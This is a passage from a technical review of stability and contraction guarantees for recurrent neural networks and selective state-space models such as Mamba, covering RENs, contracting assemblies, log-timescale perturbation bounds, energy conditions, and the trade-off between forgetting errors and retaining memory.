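Revay and colleagues tested RENs on recordings from an F-16 aircraft. A shaker on one wing vibrated the airframe, and the models had to predict the readings of three accelerometers. The data came from seven experiments of 73,728 samples each, four for training and three for testing. Each model had about 118,000 parameters, with 340 neurons in the plain RNN, 170 in the LSTM, and 150 neurons and 75 states in each REN.

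To measure sensitivity, they searched by gradient ascent for pairs of inputs whose outputs differed as much as possible relative to the inputs. Such a search gives a lower bound on the true gain. These are the results for RENs whose neurons can be computed in order, with the test error as a percentage of the size of the signal:

| Limit on the gain | Highest gain found | Test error |
|---|---|---|
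| 10 | 8.8 | 30.0% |
| 20 | 17.5 | 25.7% |
| 40 | 36.7 | 20.1% |
| 60 | 44.9 | 18.5% |
| 100 | 60.6 | 17.2% |
| None | 91.0 | 16.2% |

At the tighter limits the search came close to the guaranteed bound, so the certificate is not very conservative there. This is unusual for worst-case bounds on neural networks. Error rises steeply at the tight end. Going from no limit to a limit of 40 adds about 4 percentage points of error, and going from 40 to 10 adds another 10.

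The REN without a gain limit was slightly more accurate than the LSTM. In one example, the plain RNN amplified a small adversarial change to the input by a factor of 980, and the LSTM amplified it by a factor of 290. Neither network has an upper bound on this factor, so a better search might find a larger one.

The second benchmark was a Wiener–Hammerstein system, in which a signal passes through a linear filter, a fixed nonlinearity and another linear filter. Here the models had about 42,000 parameters. The REN again had the best trade-off. Its sensitivity was typically about 1% of the plain RNN's, compared with about 10% on the F-16 data.

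The equilibrium layer contributed much of the accuracy. An earlier class of contracting networks, the special case D = 0, had an error of 24% without a gain limit, against 16% for the REN. But the effect of a damped airframe's initial state fades anyway, as it does in the four water tanks, so this benchmark does not test how much contraction would reduce accuracy on a system that needs long-term memory.

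### Assemblies of contracting networks

A REN is one large block whose internal weights are all computed from the same matrix X. In *RNNs of RNNs*, Kozachkov, Ennis and Slotine (2021) instead build large networks from small contracting ones. Their motivation came partly from neuroscience, since brain areas exchange a great deal of feedback yet remain stable.

Connecting two stable systems can easily produce an unstable one. Take two linear neurons in continuous time, each of which decays on its own, and connect them with strength c:

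dh_1/dt = −h_1 + c h_2

dh_2/dt = −h_2 + c h_1

If c is above 1, an error shared by both neurons grows because each neuron reinforces the other. If the sign of c is reversed in the second equation, the coupling adds to one neuron's squared error exactly what it removes from the other's, so the squared distance between two runs falls at the same rate for every c.

Kozachkov and colleagues generalise this to any number of subnetworks. Let subnetwork i contract in a constant metric M_i, and let L_ij be the matrix of connections from subnetwork j to subnetwork i. Their rule is

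L_ij = B_ij − M_i⁻¹ B_jiᵀ M_j

with arbitrary matrices B_ij. This makes every pair of connections cancel in the combined metric, and the assembly contracts as fast as its slowest member. Ordinary gradient descent can train the B_ij. One-way connections are also safe and may even be nonlinear, provided that their slope has a limit. Since the result is itself a contracting network, it can serve as a module in a larger assembly.

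However, the cancellation is exact only in continuous time, and a computer has to advance the network in steps. In the example with two neurons, forward Euler steps of length η preserve contraction only if c² is below 2/η − 1. With η = 0.1, the limit on c is about 4.4. Certifying an assembly therefore requires checking that the step is short enough for the trained connections.

Kozachkov and colleagues derive several tests for whether a module is contracting. In the best-performing design, the Sparse Combo Net, each module has fixed random weights that pass one of these tests. Training adjusts only the input and output layers and the connections between modules. In a second design, the SVD Combo Net, all the weights are trainable.

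They tested these networks on image classification, feeding in one pixel at a time. The benchmarks were MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each, and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs with 1,024 pixels each. In the permuted version of MNIST, the pixels come in a fixed scrambled order. The best scores, with published results for other models, were:

| Model | Parameters | MNIST | Permuted MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
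|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 68,000 | 97.3% | 92.7% | 59.7% |
| Sparse Combo Net | 130,000 | 99.0% | 96.9% | 65.7% |
| Lipschitz RNN | 134,000 | 99.4% | 96.3% | 64.2% |
| Transformer | 500,000 | 98.9% | 97.9% | 62.2% |
| S4 | 7.9 million | 99.6% | 98.7% | 91.1% |

The Lipschitz RNN also has a claimed stability guarantee. S4, a state-space model, scores much higher than the Sparse Combo Net on CIFAR-10, but it has 60 times as many parameters, so the table doesn't show how much of the gap comes from the stability constraint. Over ten training runs on CIFAR-10, the Sparse Combo Net averaged 64.7% accuracy and never fell below 63.7%.

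Surprisingly, modules with frozen random weights did better than trained ones. The SVD Combo Net, whose modules were trained, levelled off near 95% on permuted MNIST and never reached 55% on CIFAR-10. Sparsity seems to explain part of the difference. The best network had 16 modules of 32 neurons, with only 3.3% of the possible connections inside each module, or about one per neuron. A sparse matrix can have larger weights than a dense one and still pass the contraction test, and making the weights smaller at the same sparsity lowered accuracy.

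When Kozachkov and colleagues dropped the rule for the connections between modules in a control experiment, accuracy on permuted MNIST fell from 96.7% to 47.0%. The constraint therefore helped this architecture learn, but the task does not require it, since the LSTM reached 92.7% without it.

They acknowledge that the method uses only constant metrics, which may exclude useful networks, and that it relies on negative feedback, which is only one of the ways to keep an assembly stable. They also note that writing each weight matrix as a product of others adds parameters and can slow training. They had tested the method only on image classification, and did not know whether it would perform as well in much larger networks.

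### An error in earlier proofs

Kozachkov and colleagues also point out that several machine learning papers, including the one that introduced AntisymmetricRNN, mistakenly claim that a continuous-time network is stable if all the eigenvalues of its Jacobian have negative real parts at every state. This condition does not guarantee stability in general, for the same reason that eigenvalues below 1 at every step do not guarantee it in discrete time.

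In a two-neuron network with dh/dt = −h + tanh(Wh + u), where W has rows (0, 4) and (−4, 0), both eigenvalues of the Jacobian have real part −1 whatever the tanh slopes. But if the input alternately saturates the first and second neurons for one unit of time each, while keeping the other neuron where tanh is steepest, a small error grows about 1.9-fold every two units of time.

Kozachkov et al. and Gokhale et al. both use matrices of this form to prove that no constant metric can certify such a network. Kozachkov et al. left open whether a metric that varies with the state or time could do so. The alternating input rules this out for connections of strength 4 if the inputs are unrestricted, because errors that keep growing cannot be shrinking in any valid metric. Kozachkov et al. do prove, however, that a similar eigenvalue condition implies contraction if the activation slopes change slowly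 enough. AntisymmetricRNN was stable in its published experiments, but the paper's argument does not prove that it always will be.

### A sharper condition and its parameterisation

In April 2026, Gokhale and colleagues published conditions for networks of the form dh/dt = −h + σ(Wh + u), along with the discrete-time LMI for the plain tanh network. The continuous-time network contracts at rate c, so that distances in the metric M shrink like e^{−ct}, if the matrix with block rows

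(2(1 − c)M, −M − WᵀQ) and (−M − QW, 2Q)

has no negative eigenvalue, for some positive definite M and some diagonal Q with positive entries.

They compare eight such conditions, which cover continuous and discrete time, two arrangements of the activation, and activations that either never decrease or are allowed to. The continuous-time condition for non-decreasing activations allows the most weight matrices. Any weight matrix W that meets a discrete-time condition also meets the corresponding continuous-time condition, but not vice versa. For example, a neuron that strongly inhibits itself is harmless in continuous time but can overshoot further at every step in discrete time.

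They call the conditions sharp, which Gokhale and colleagues explain in a longer paper to mean that no tighter condition follows from the slope inequality by this method of proof. A network that fails the condition may still contract. For a symmetric W the condition is exact, since it holds whenever the largest eigenvalue of W is below 1, and a linear network would be unstable otherwise. The condition is practical to check because it avoids testing every corner of the slope box, and the computing time grows only polynomially with the number of neurons.

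The condition leads directly to a formula for W. Eliminating the second block row turns it into

(M + QW)ᵀQ⁻¹(M + QW) ⪯ 4(1 − c)M

If c is below 1, this is equivalent to saying that the matrix

S = Q^{−1/2}(M + QW)M^{−1/2} / (2√(1 − c))

has norm at most 1. Solving for W gives

W = 2√(1 − c) Q^{−1/2} S M^{1/2} − Q⁻¹M

W satisfies the condition if and only if it has this form. To remove the remaining constraints on M, Q and S, Gokhale and colleagues compute S as X(I + XᵀX)^{−1/2}, M as YᵀY + εI, and the diagonal entries of Q as exponentials, with X and Y unconstrained.

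For a single neuron, M and Q are numbers, and with r = √(M/Q) the formula becomes W = 2√(1 − c) S r − r². Since S lies between −1 and 1, W can take any value up to 1 − c and no higher. These are exactly the weights for which the neuron contracts at rate c, so in this case the formula doesn't exclude any weight that meets the condition.

Gokhale and colleagues tested the formula on image classifiers that receive the whole image as a constant input and run until the state settles. A separate network computes the free parameters from the image, so each image gets its own W. The classifier reached 99.33% accuracy on MNIST with 89,000 parameters and 78.3% on CIFAR-10 with 134,000. An earlier model of the same general type, monDEQ, had reached 74.0% on CIFAR-10 with 172,000 parameters. These scores are not comparable with those of the Sparse Combo Net, which received each image one pixel at a time.

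Contraction guarantees that the classifier settles on one answer for each image, whatever its starting state. This guarantee would not extend to a model that reads a new input at every step, because the metric here depends on the input, and alternating between updates that lack a common metric can make errors grow. The design also sets no overall limit on the gain, because Gokhale and colleagues wanted the output to respond more strongly to some images than to others.

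Their longer paper also proves that if a network of interconnected RNNs satisfies the condition, and no module feeds its output back to itself, then every module must satisfy the condition on its own. Such connections can preserve this certificate but cannot create it for a module that lacks it. Extending the approach to LSTMs and transformers remains future work.

### Speed and size

The main practical complaint about RENs is that they are slow. Their neurons have to be computed one after another, so they make poor use of graphics processors, which are fast because they do many calculations at once. Barbara, Wang and Manchester (2025), in *R2DN*, remove this bottleneck by setting D to zero and replacing the activation with a deep feedforward network whose Lipschitz constant is at most 1. The linear part has a gain below 1 on the path that leads back to this network, so an error shrinks each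 time it goes round the loop. Contraction then holds by construction, as in a REN, and the feedforward network can be of any type that has a known method for enforcing the Lipschitz limit.

On one graphics processor, a step of the F-16 model took 12.6 microseconds, compared with 283 for a REN of similar size. Across five tasks, the new network was 14.5 to 45.7 times as fast as a REN. It was slightly less accurate on the F-16 data and on CIFAR-10, but more accurate at estimating the hidden state of a simulated reaction. Barbara and colleagues have not yet worked out which kinds of behaviour each design captures better.

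Size is a harder problem, because a REN with n states and q neurons needs a matrix X with (2n + q)² entries. The F-16 model had only 75 states, but its X had 90,000 entries. A model with 10,000 states and 20,000 neurons would need 1.6 billion. Every training step must also recompute the weights from X, which includes solving equations with the n × n matrix E.

Some stability guarantees require less computation but cover fewer networks. *Incremental stability in p=1 and p=∞* (2026) measures distance with the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms and gives a direct parameterisation in which certifying a layer of width d takes on the order of d² operations. The parameterisation guarantees only that distances between trajectories never grow, which is weaker than contraction, and it excludes some stable linear systems, even in two dimensions. The paper's experiments are toy problems, one of them with four nodes.

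*Provable State Estimation with Recurrent Models* (2026) replaces the standard GRU update with one that contracts for any parameter values. Its network has 128 latent dimensions per layer. The paper reports the eigenvalue that must stay negative for contraction, measured in the trained network over 26,888 time steps. The worst value in the first layer was −2.16, which is far from zero but less negative than the −2.5 that the paper's formula gives. Such a check takes little effort and can reveal a difference between the network in the proof and the one in the code.

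The largest of these networks with a reported size is Gokhale and colleagues' image classifier, which has 134,000 parameters. The largest that processes sequences is the Sparse Combo Net, which has 130,000. Qwen3.8-27B is about 200,000 times as large as either. No result rules out much larger contracting networks, but nobody has yet shown that these methods keep their accuracy at that scale.

Barbara and colleagues suggest two ways to make the parameter count grow in proportion to the number of states instead of its square. One replaces X with a much smaller matrix plus a diagonal term. The other splits the linear part into many small parallel systems, in the extreme case each with a single number as its state. They have not tested either in detail.

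## State-space models whose decay rate depends on the input

State-space layers, the recurrent part of several large language models, already have the form that Barbara and colleagues suggested, with many small linear systems in parallel. Their stability is easy to guarantee when the decay rates are constant. In Mamba, the input sets the decay rate at every step, so a wrong input can change how much of the stored state is kept as well as what is added to it.

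### Fixed decay

A state-space layer advances the linear differential equation dh/dt = Ah + Bu in steps of length Δ. Each step multiplies the old state by the matrix e^{ΔA}. An injected error is multiplied by the same matrix, so every injected error fades if and only if all eigenvalues of A have negative real parts. The difference between two runs obeys the same linear equation as a single run, so ISS and incremental ISS coincide for such a layer.

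A is usually diagonal, with entries −λ. Training adjusts a free parameter a, and the layer sets λ = e^a, which is positive for every a. Each entry of the state keeps a fraction e^{−λΔ} of its value per step. Some layers use complex entries with real part −λ, which let the state oscillate while the magnitude of each entry shrinks by the same factor.

*When control meets large language models* (2026), a survey, warns that negative diagonal entries do not guarantee stability, because stability depends on the eigenvalues. The eigenvalues of a diagonal matrix are its diagonal entries, so in that case negative entries do guarantee stability. The warning matters for variants that add off-diagonal entries, as some of the "sparse Mamba" models in the survey do. For example, the matrix with rows (−1, 3) and (3, −1) has a negative diagonal but is unstable because one of its eigenvalues is 2.

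Fixed decay also makes a layer easier to analyse and train. *Generalization Error Analysis for Selective State-Space Models Through the Lens of Attention* (2025) notes that deep stacks of stable fixed layers have known bounds on the gap between training and test error, and that these bounds do not grow with sequence length. *Block-Biased Mamba for Long-Range Sequence Processing* (2025) reports that S4D, a diagonal layer with fixed decay, tends to train reliably on a benchmark of long sequences, while Mamba's training is unstable. The paper attributes this instability to the input-dependent timescale, which gets harder to optimise as sequences lengthen. Unstable training does not imply an unstable state, so a model that was hard to train may still recover well from errors.

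### One cell of Mamba

A layer with fixed decay forgets at the same speed whatever it reads. Mamba, which Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced in 2023, computes the step length Δ_t from the current input, along with the vector B_t that writes to the state and the vector C_t that reads from it. Δ_t is the timescale. Since A is still diagonal, the layer splits into cells that each hold one number. Humphries and Midgley (2026), in *A Log-Timescale Perturbation Bound for Selective State Space Models*, write a cell as

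h_t = Ā_t h_{t−1} + (1 − Ā_t) c_t, with Ā_t = exp(−λΔ_t)

Here c_t = B_t u_t/λ is the value towards which the input pulls the state. Each step takes a weighted average of the old state and c_t, and the timescale sets the weights. For λ = 1:

| Timescale Δ | Share of the old state kept | Steps to halve an error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 99.9% | 693 |
| 0.01 | 99.0% | 69 |
| 0.1 | 90.5% | 7 |
| 1 | 36.8% | less than 1 |
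| 5 | 0.7% | less than 1 |

At Δ = 0.01 the cell has a long memory, and at Δ = 5 a single input erases nearly all of it. In one small model that Humphries and Midgley trained, λ ranged from 0.91 to 17.1 and the design limited the timescale Δ to between 0.001 and 0.1. The slowest cell could therefore take about 760 steps to halve an error, while the fastest could remove 82% of it in one step.

As in a GRU, the weighted average keeps the state between −M and M if the state starts in that range and every c_t lies within it. Such an M exists because each Mamba block normalises its input first. General-purpose verification software can easily overestimate this bound if it treats the two occurrences of Ā_t as unrelated numbers, because it then combines the weakest forgetting with the strongest input. On the trained model, this gave a limit on the state about 95 times too large.

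Mamba's released code adds Δ_t B_t u_t where the exact formula has (1 − Ā_t)c_t. The two terms nearly agree when Δ_t is small, but at λΔ_t = 5 the code's term is about five times as large. Bounds for the released version therefore also need an upper limit on Δ_t.

### A displaced state with unchanged inputs

Suppose that an error e_0 displaces the state and the inputs are the same in both runs. The c_t terms cancel, leaving

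e_t = exp(−λ(Δ_1 + … + Δ_t)) e_0

Every diagonal matrix with entries between 0 and 1 shrinks Euclidean length, so these updates, unlike the matrices B and Bᵀ, never increase the error, whatever order they are applied in. The overshoot constant K is therefore 1.

The error fades completely only if the sum of the timescales grows without limit. Mamba computes each timescale with the softplus function, Δ = ln(1 + e^z), where z depends on the input. Δ is always positive, but it approaches zero as z becomes more negative. If the timescales were 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, their sum would never exceed 1.65, and with λ = 1 about 19% of the error would remain forever. The cell is contracting, meaning that one rate α below 1 holds for all inputs, only if the timescale has a positive lower limit, or floor.

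Halloran, Gulati and Roysdon (2024) reach a similar result in *Mamba State-Space Models Are Lyapunov-Stable Learners* using the Lyapunov exponent. For one cell, this exponent is −λ times the average timescale, so it cannot be positive. They also say that nearby runs converge whenever the largest exponent is zero or negative. This is true for negative exponents but not always for zero, because the cell with timescales 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on has an exponent of zero and its runs stay apart.

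Halloran and colleagues' proof differentiates the new state with respect to the old one while holding Δ_t, B_t and C_t at their nominal values. This is enough for a disturbance at one step, because afterwards the two runs receive the same inputs and the remaining difference cannot grow. But they were interested in 16-bit arithmetic, where rounding alters the inputs and timescales at every step.

For that case they rely on experiments. They ran Mamba models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and compared accuracy in 32-bit and 16-bit arithmetic. With bf16, a 16-bit format, the scores differed from the 32-bit scores by an average of 0.48 percentage points, compared with 0.41 for Pythia transformers trained on the same text. After fine-tuning, the average differences were 0.18 points for Mamba and 0.28 for Pythia.

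This evidence is weaker than it looks. Mamba and Pythia models of this size score close to 25% on MMLU, the score expected from guessing, so their accuracy has little room to fall. Each question also needs only one short prediction, whereas the bf16 losses that Weng and colleagues measured in Qwen3.5-9B came from answers of up to 32,000 tokens.

### A changed input also changes the timescale

Now let the inputs differ. The perturbed run has its own timescales, its own retained share Ã_t, its own target values c̃_t and its own states p_t. Subtracting one update from the other gives

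e_t = Ā_t e_{t−1} + (1 − Ā_t)(c_t − c̃_t) + (Ā_t − Ã_t)(p_{t−1} − c̃_t)

where e_t = h_t − p_t. The opening term is the old error, reduced as before. The middle term comes from the difference in what the two inputs write. The last term arises because the runs disagree about how far to move: one replaces more of its state than the other does.

A layer with fixed decay has no such last term. If its target values never change by more than η, neither does its state.

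In *A Control-Theoretic View of Mamba on Stability and Robustness* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the disagreement over timescales produces an error bound that grows in proportion to sequence length. For one cell, if the two timescales differ by at most d, then Ā_t and Ã_t differ by at most λd. The state and the target value can be 2M apart, so each step can add 2Mλd to the error. With M = λ = 1 and d = 0.0001, the bound is 0.2 after 1,000 steps and 2 after 10,000. A bound of 2 is uninformative because both states lie between −1 and 1 and so can't differ by more than 2 anyway.

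A floor on the timescale stops this growth because old contributions then decay at a guaranteed rate. With a floor of 0.001, the bound in the example levels off near 0.2. But for small floors this limit is inversely proportional to the floor, and the provable floor for a softplus timescale may be tiny. Humphries and Midgley could certify a floor of only about 10^−21 for one trained model.

The same difficulty appeared with LSTMs and GRUs, where the factors 1/(1 − F) and 1/(1 − Z) became very large when a gate could come close to 1.

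### Measuring the change as a ratio

Humphries and Midgley avoid the floor by measuring the difference between timescales as a ratio. They assume that Δ_t and Δ̃_t differ by at most a factor e^ρ at every step, so that their logarithms differ by at most ρ. Their lemma then states that

|Ā_t − Ã_t| ≤ (e^ρ − 1)(1 − Ā_t)

The function 1 − e^{−x} starts at zero and flattens as x grows, so multiplying x by a factor k above 1 multiplies the function by at most k. A timescale that is 1% longer therefore raises the weight of the new input by at most 1%. When the timescale is so short that the cell's state barely changes, a 1% difference in that change has little effect.

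Putting the lemma into the error equation gives

|e_t| ≤ Ā_t |e_{t−1}| + (1 − Ā_t) E, where E = η + 2M(e^ρ − 1)

This is again a weighted average, now of the old error and the constant E, so two runs that start from the same state between −M and M never differ by more than E, however long the sequence and however short the timescales. If two runs instead start more than E apart, the gap never exceeds its initial size.

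The argument depends on the fact that Mamba uses one number, Δ_t, to set both how much the cell forgets and how much it writes. When forgetting almost stops, writing almost stops too, which leaves little new error to accumulate.

The bound is also close to the best possible. Humphries and Midgley construct two runs whose target values alternate between M and −M. The nominal run gives slightly more weight to the positive values and the perturbed run gives slightly more to the negative ones. With very short timescales, each state becomes a long-run average, and the averages settle 2M tanh(ρ/2) apart. For M = 1 and η = 0:

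| Ratio of the timescales | Bound E | Gap in the construction |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 1.11 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| 1.65 | 1.30 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 0.67 |

For small changes, the bound is about twice the gap that the construction reaches. A numerical search over other pairs of runs found none with a larger gap. Once the timescales differ by more than a factor of two, the bound exceeds 2M and is weaker than the limit that already follows from the states being bounded.

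The ratio is also easier to control than the difference when the timescale Δ is a softplus of z, because a change of 0.01 in z alters Δ by at most about 1%, however small Δ is. If an engineer knows only an additive limit d and a floor, converting them into a ratio gives a bound close to the older one.

The theorem applies only when A is diagonal and the decay factors are real numbers between 0 and 1. It therefore doesn't cover Mamba-3, whose state updates are complex-valued, or the Gated DeltaNet layers in Qwen3.8-27B, which multiply the state by non-diagonal matrices.

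### From one cell to a block

A Mamba block normalises its input, projects it, mixes it with the three previous positions and computes Δ, B and C from the result. It then runs the recurrence in its cells and applies the readout, a gate and another projection. Humphries and Midgley carried their bound through all these stages to get a certificate that holds for every input to the block.

They tested it on small models with two blocks, trained on one day of order-book records for SPY, an exchange-traded fund. The models predict the price change over the next 100 updates. One version restricted the timescale to between 0.001 and 0.1, and the other used Mamba's softplus. This table gives the largest possible change in the first block's output per unit of change in its normalised input:

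| | Restricted timescale | Softplus timescale |
|---|---|---|
| Log-timescale bound, any length | 9.3 million | 18.5 million |
| Additive bound, 5,000 steps | 5.0 billion | 359 billion |
| Additive bound with the certified floor, unlimited length | 216 million | about 4 × 10^26 |

The additive bound was the tighter one for at most the first eight steps with the restricted timescale, and never with softplus.

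Even the better certificate is far too loose for its numerical bound to be useful. It guarantees only that a change of one millionth in the normalised input will move the output by no more than 9. Humphries and Midgley used gradient ascent to search for damaging input changes of that size, and the certified values were between 3 × 10^5 and 3 × 10^6 times as large as the largest output changes they found. A better search might find larger output changes, so the true ratios could be lower.

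To see where the slack enters, they compared the certified change after each stage with the largest change that random disturbances caused there. In the first block of the restricted version, the ratios were:

| After this stage | Certified change divided by observed change |
|---|---|
| Input to the cells | 8 |
| B_t | 134 |
| Target values c_t | 537 |
| Latent state | 15,400 |
| Readout | 324,000 |
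| Block output | 46.5 million |

The last ratio exceeds the one from the gradient search because random disturbances are a weak test. The recurrence accounts for a factor of about 29, while the gate and output projection contribute a factor of more than 140. A sharper theorem about the cell would barely help, since it could gain at most a factor of two for small changes.

Most of the slack comes from assuming the worst possible value at every stage at once. When Humphries and Midgley instead used the timescales that occurred for a particular input to bound the effect of small changes around it, the bound was at most 12.7 times what the search found. That is tight enough to be informative, but it covers only the neighbourhood of that input. When the timescales are known, it also hardly matters whether their change is measured as a ratio or a difference.

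Rounding also limits the certificates. In 32-bit arithmetic, each cell accumulates up to about 1,100 times the rounding error of one step. For input changes of one millionth, this accumulated error exceeded the certified change in about half the cells. In bf16, a retained share above roughly 0.998 rounds to exactly 1. The slowest cells then no longer decay, the update is no longer a weighted average, and the theorem does not apply.

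### Energy conditions

Zubić and Scaramuzza (2025), in *Regularity and Stability Properties of Selective SSMs with Discontinuous Gating*, analyze stability without requiring a diagonal A. They work in continuous time and treat the input as two signals. A selection signal x determines the matrices A, B and C, while a driving input u enters through B. In Mamba both signals are the same token, but separating them shows which guarantees apply to the token's effect on the matrices and which apply to its effect as a driving input.

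The central object is a storage function V(h), which plays the part of stored energy. A system is strictly dissipative if V never rises faster than

u·y − β‖h‖²

where y is the output, u·y is the power that the input supplies, and β > 0 sets a minimum rate of loss. With no driving input the power is zero, so V can only fall. If V also lies between k_1‖h‖² and k_2‖h‖², the state obeys

‖h(t)‖ ≤ √(k_2/k_1) e^{−βt/(2k_2)} ‖h(0)‖

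for every selection signal. The square root is the same overshoot constant that a contraction metric produces.

For a bound under continuing inputs, they ask for a single positive definite matrix Q such that, in the simplest case of a constant Q,

QA + AᵀQ ⪯ −2δQ

for some δ > 0 and every A that the selection signal can produce. If B is also bounded, the system is ISS in u for all selection signals. This is the common metric again, in continuous time. Mamba's diagonal A satisfies it with Q equal to the identity, but if one unit of time is one token, the decay rate is λΔ_t, and δ exists only if the timescale has a floor.

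The guarantee holds for every pair of signals, so it still holds when x and u are the same token. In that case it limits the size of the state, but not how far apart two runs on different tokens can be, because their selection signals also differ. Humphries and Midgley's bound covers the effect of that difference.

Zubić and Scaramuzza also derive a result they call irreversible forgetting. Suppose that one quadratic storage function is valid for every selection signal but assigns zero energy to some direction of the state. Then no selection signal can make the state along that direction affect the output. If one could, an input that opposed the output could extract energy from a state that had none. The number of zero-energy directions can grow over time but never shrink. This result concerns the case β = 0, because strict dissipativity rules out such directions. Zubić and Scaramuzza do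 not claim that trained Mamba models have such a storage function.

A discrete version of the energy condition can serve as a training penalty. In a forecasting network that combines Mamba with an attention branch, this penalty cut the average violation of the condition by 92% across seven datasets and four forecast lengths, and left forecast error on clean data almost unchanged. Some violations remained, so the trained networks had no certificate.

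Zubić and Scaramuzza then corrupted the test inputs with noise, spikes, gaps and similar faults. The penalty again sharply reduced violations and shrank the largest states by about 4%, but it did not improve the forecasts. The corruption raised their error by 127% with or without the penalty. They suggest that the rest of the network determines most of the damage. The penalty may also have had little instability to remove, since errors in a Mamba cell already shrink when the inputs are unchanged.

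### Errors in a stack of layers

Language models stack dozens of these layers. If two runs on the same text differ by an error in one layer's state, that layer's output can differ too. This output is the input to the next layer, so the error also alters the timescales there. Only the layer where the error first enters, and those below it, receive the same inputs in both runs.

An error can therefore grow as it passes from lower cells to upper ones, even though no cell amplifies its own, as happened when one tanh neuron fed another. Suppose two cells each keep 99% of their state per step, and the upper one reads ten times the state of the lower one. If an error of 1 enters the lower cell, the upper cell's error peaks at 3.7 around step 100 and does not drop below 1 until about step 356. Decay is fixed in this example, but in Mamba, differences in timescale between the two trajectories also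 add to the upper cell's error.

The error in this example eventually fades because a layer's state never affects the layers below it while the text is fixed. Once the model reads its own output, a layer's state can affect the layers below it. The incremental ISS argument for stacked Decoupled-Gate layers also applies to a stack of Mamba layers with a lower bound on every timescale.

Useful error bounds are harder to obtain for a whole stack of blocks than for a single one, because each block adds its output to its input through a residual connection, which passes any error upwards undiminished. If each of 64 blocks added just a tenth of the incoming error in the same direction, the total error would grow about 450-fold.

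Certified bounds multiply in the same way, but with far larger factors. Humphries and Midgley certify each block only with respect to its normalised input, and do not combine the bounds across blocks. Normalisation stretched small changes by a factor of at most 3.9 at the inputs that occurred, but by about 653 at an input whose entries are all equal. A certificate that covers every input has to allow for the larger factor. For just two blocks of the restricted model, the product of the certified factors is more than 10^19.

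Zubić and Scaramuzza likewise name the step from the recurrent core to the full network as an open problem. *Mamba Sequence Modeling meets Model Predictive Control* (2026) encounters the same problem when using Mamba to predict a system's behaviour inside a controller that plans ahead. It gives no proof that the combination is stable. An existing framework could provide one, given Lipschitz bounds for the complete Mamba network. The paper sketches how to derive local bounds stage by stage and leaves the full analysis to later work.

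In hybrid models, attention layers can prevent an error from fading. They cache what they compute at each position and may use it much later, so the effect of a temporary error in a recurrent layer can stay in the cache after the recurrent state has recovered.

### Overwriting the state

The decay that removes an injected error from a cell also lets an input erase correct information, as the attack on Mamba showed. With λ = 1, five consecutive inputs with a timescale of 1 leave 0.7% of the cell's previous contents.

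Bounds for small input changes do not protect against word substitutions. Replacing one word with another can change a timescale from 0.01 to 5, a ratio of 500, and the log-timescale bound is uninformative at ratios of 2 or more. Such bounds are better suited to streams of measurements, where errors are small and frequent, than to text, where the smallest possible change is a whole token.

Mamba cannot look back at earlier tokens once its state has lost them, so later layers cannot recover the lost information unless they kept a copy. Le Mercier and colleagues point out that attention layers in a hybrid model may partly compensate, because they can still retrieve the earlier text from their cache, though the cache also preserves errors.

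Recent inputs can dominate without any deliberate overwriting. *Understanding and Mitigating Bottlenecks of State Space Models* (2025) corrupted either the first or the last few tokens of sequences in a classification task. Corruption at the end harmed state-space models more than corruption at the start, while a transformer was about equally sensitive to both. The paper argues that this bias is inherent in state-space models whatever their weights, and that fine-tuning a language model to follow its system prompt, which comes first, may therefore not remove it.

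A single selective cell can retain a token's contribution over a long sequence, so "whatever their weights" is too strong. For example, if a cell with λ = 1 processes an important token with a timescale of 5 and the next 1,000 tokens with a timescale of 0.0001, it still retains 90% of the important token's contribution to its state. But each later token helps determine its own timescale, so the contribution lasts only as long as all of those timescales stay short.

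A ceiling on the timescale would limit how much any short input can erase. With a ceiling of 0.1 and λ = 1, five tokens leave at least 61% of the old state. The decay rate also needs a limit, since a cell with λ = 17.1 could lose all but 0.02% over the same five tokens. Humphries and Midgley's restricted model had such a ceiling, but they chose its range to match Mamba's usual starting values and did not study it as a defence. The ceiling would also slow recovery. A cell with λ = 1 that cannot lose more than 10% of its state in one step needs at least seven steps to halve an injected error.

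## What a contracting state has to forget

Every contracting model faces the same conflict as a Mamba cell between removing errors and keeping information, for a simple reason:

1. Contraction shrinks the difference between any two states that receive the same inputs, whatever caused the difference.
2. A memory of a past event is a difference between states. If the model ends up in the same state whether or not the event happened, nothing it does later can depend on the event unless a new input mentions it.
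3. The trace of an event from t steps ago is therefore at most Kα^t times its original size.

An old input's influence on a contracting state fades, but the model forgets that input only if the rest of the model cannot detect arbitrarily small differences in the state. For example, the update h_{t+1} = h_t/3 + u_t, with inputs of 0 or 1, contracts with α = 1/3, yet in exact arithmetic its state records the whole input history as the digits of a number in base 3. An input from 40 steps ago changes that number by about 10^−19, which is too small a difference for 64-bit floating-point numbers near 1 to represent.

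The argument applies only to the latent state. Contraction does not erase what the network learned in training, because the weights are part of the update itself. Forgetting can also be the goal. In *Provable State Estimation with Recurrent Models*, the network starts from an arbitrary guess about a system's condition, and contraction erases the effect of that guess.

The conflict remains if contraction is weakened to incremental ISS. *State-space fading memory* (Bainier, Chaillet and colleagues, 2026) describes forgetting with a memory kernel, a weight between 0 and 1 that falls to zero with the age of an input. It proves that an incrementally ISS system in continuous time has such a kernel if its update rule is fixed, its inputs share a common bound and its starting states lie in a bounded set. The fading may be slower than exponential.

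### The truncation lemma

Miller and Hardt (2019), in *Stable Recurrent Models*, worked out how many past inputs can matter. For a model that contracts in ordinary distance (K = 1), let L_u be the Lipschitz constant of the update with respect to its input, and let B_u be the largest norm of any input. The state starts at zero, and a zero input leaves it there. They compared the full model at step t with a truncated copy that starts from zero at step t − k and reads only the last k inputs.

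1. The contraction and Lipschitz bounds together give ‖h_{t+1}‖ ≤ α‖h_t‖ + L_u B_u. Summing the geometric series shows that the full model's state is never longer than L_u B_u/(1 − α).
2. At step t − k the truncated copy is at zero, so its distance from the full model is the length of the full model's state, which is at most L_u B_u/(1 − α).
3. Both then read the same k inputs, and each step multiplies the distance by at most α. At step t it is at most α^k L_u B_u/(1 − α).

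This is below a tolerance ε as soon as

k ≥ ln(L_u B_u / ((1 − α)ε)) / ln(1/α)

With α = 0.9, L_u B_u = 1 and ε = 0.01, the formula gives 65.6, so a window of 66 steps is enough. Replacing all older inputs with entirely different ones would change the state by at most 0.02.

| Contraction rate α | Window for a tolerance of 0.01 |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 |
| 0.9 | 66 |
| 0.99 | 917 |
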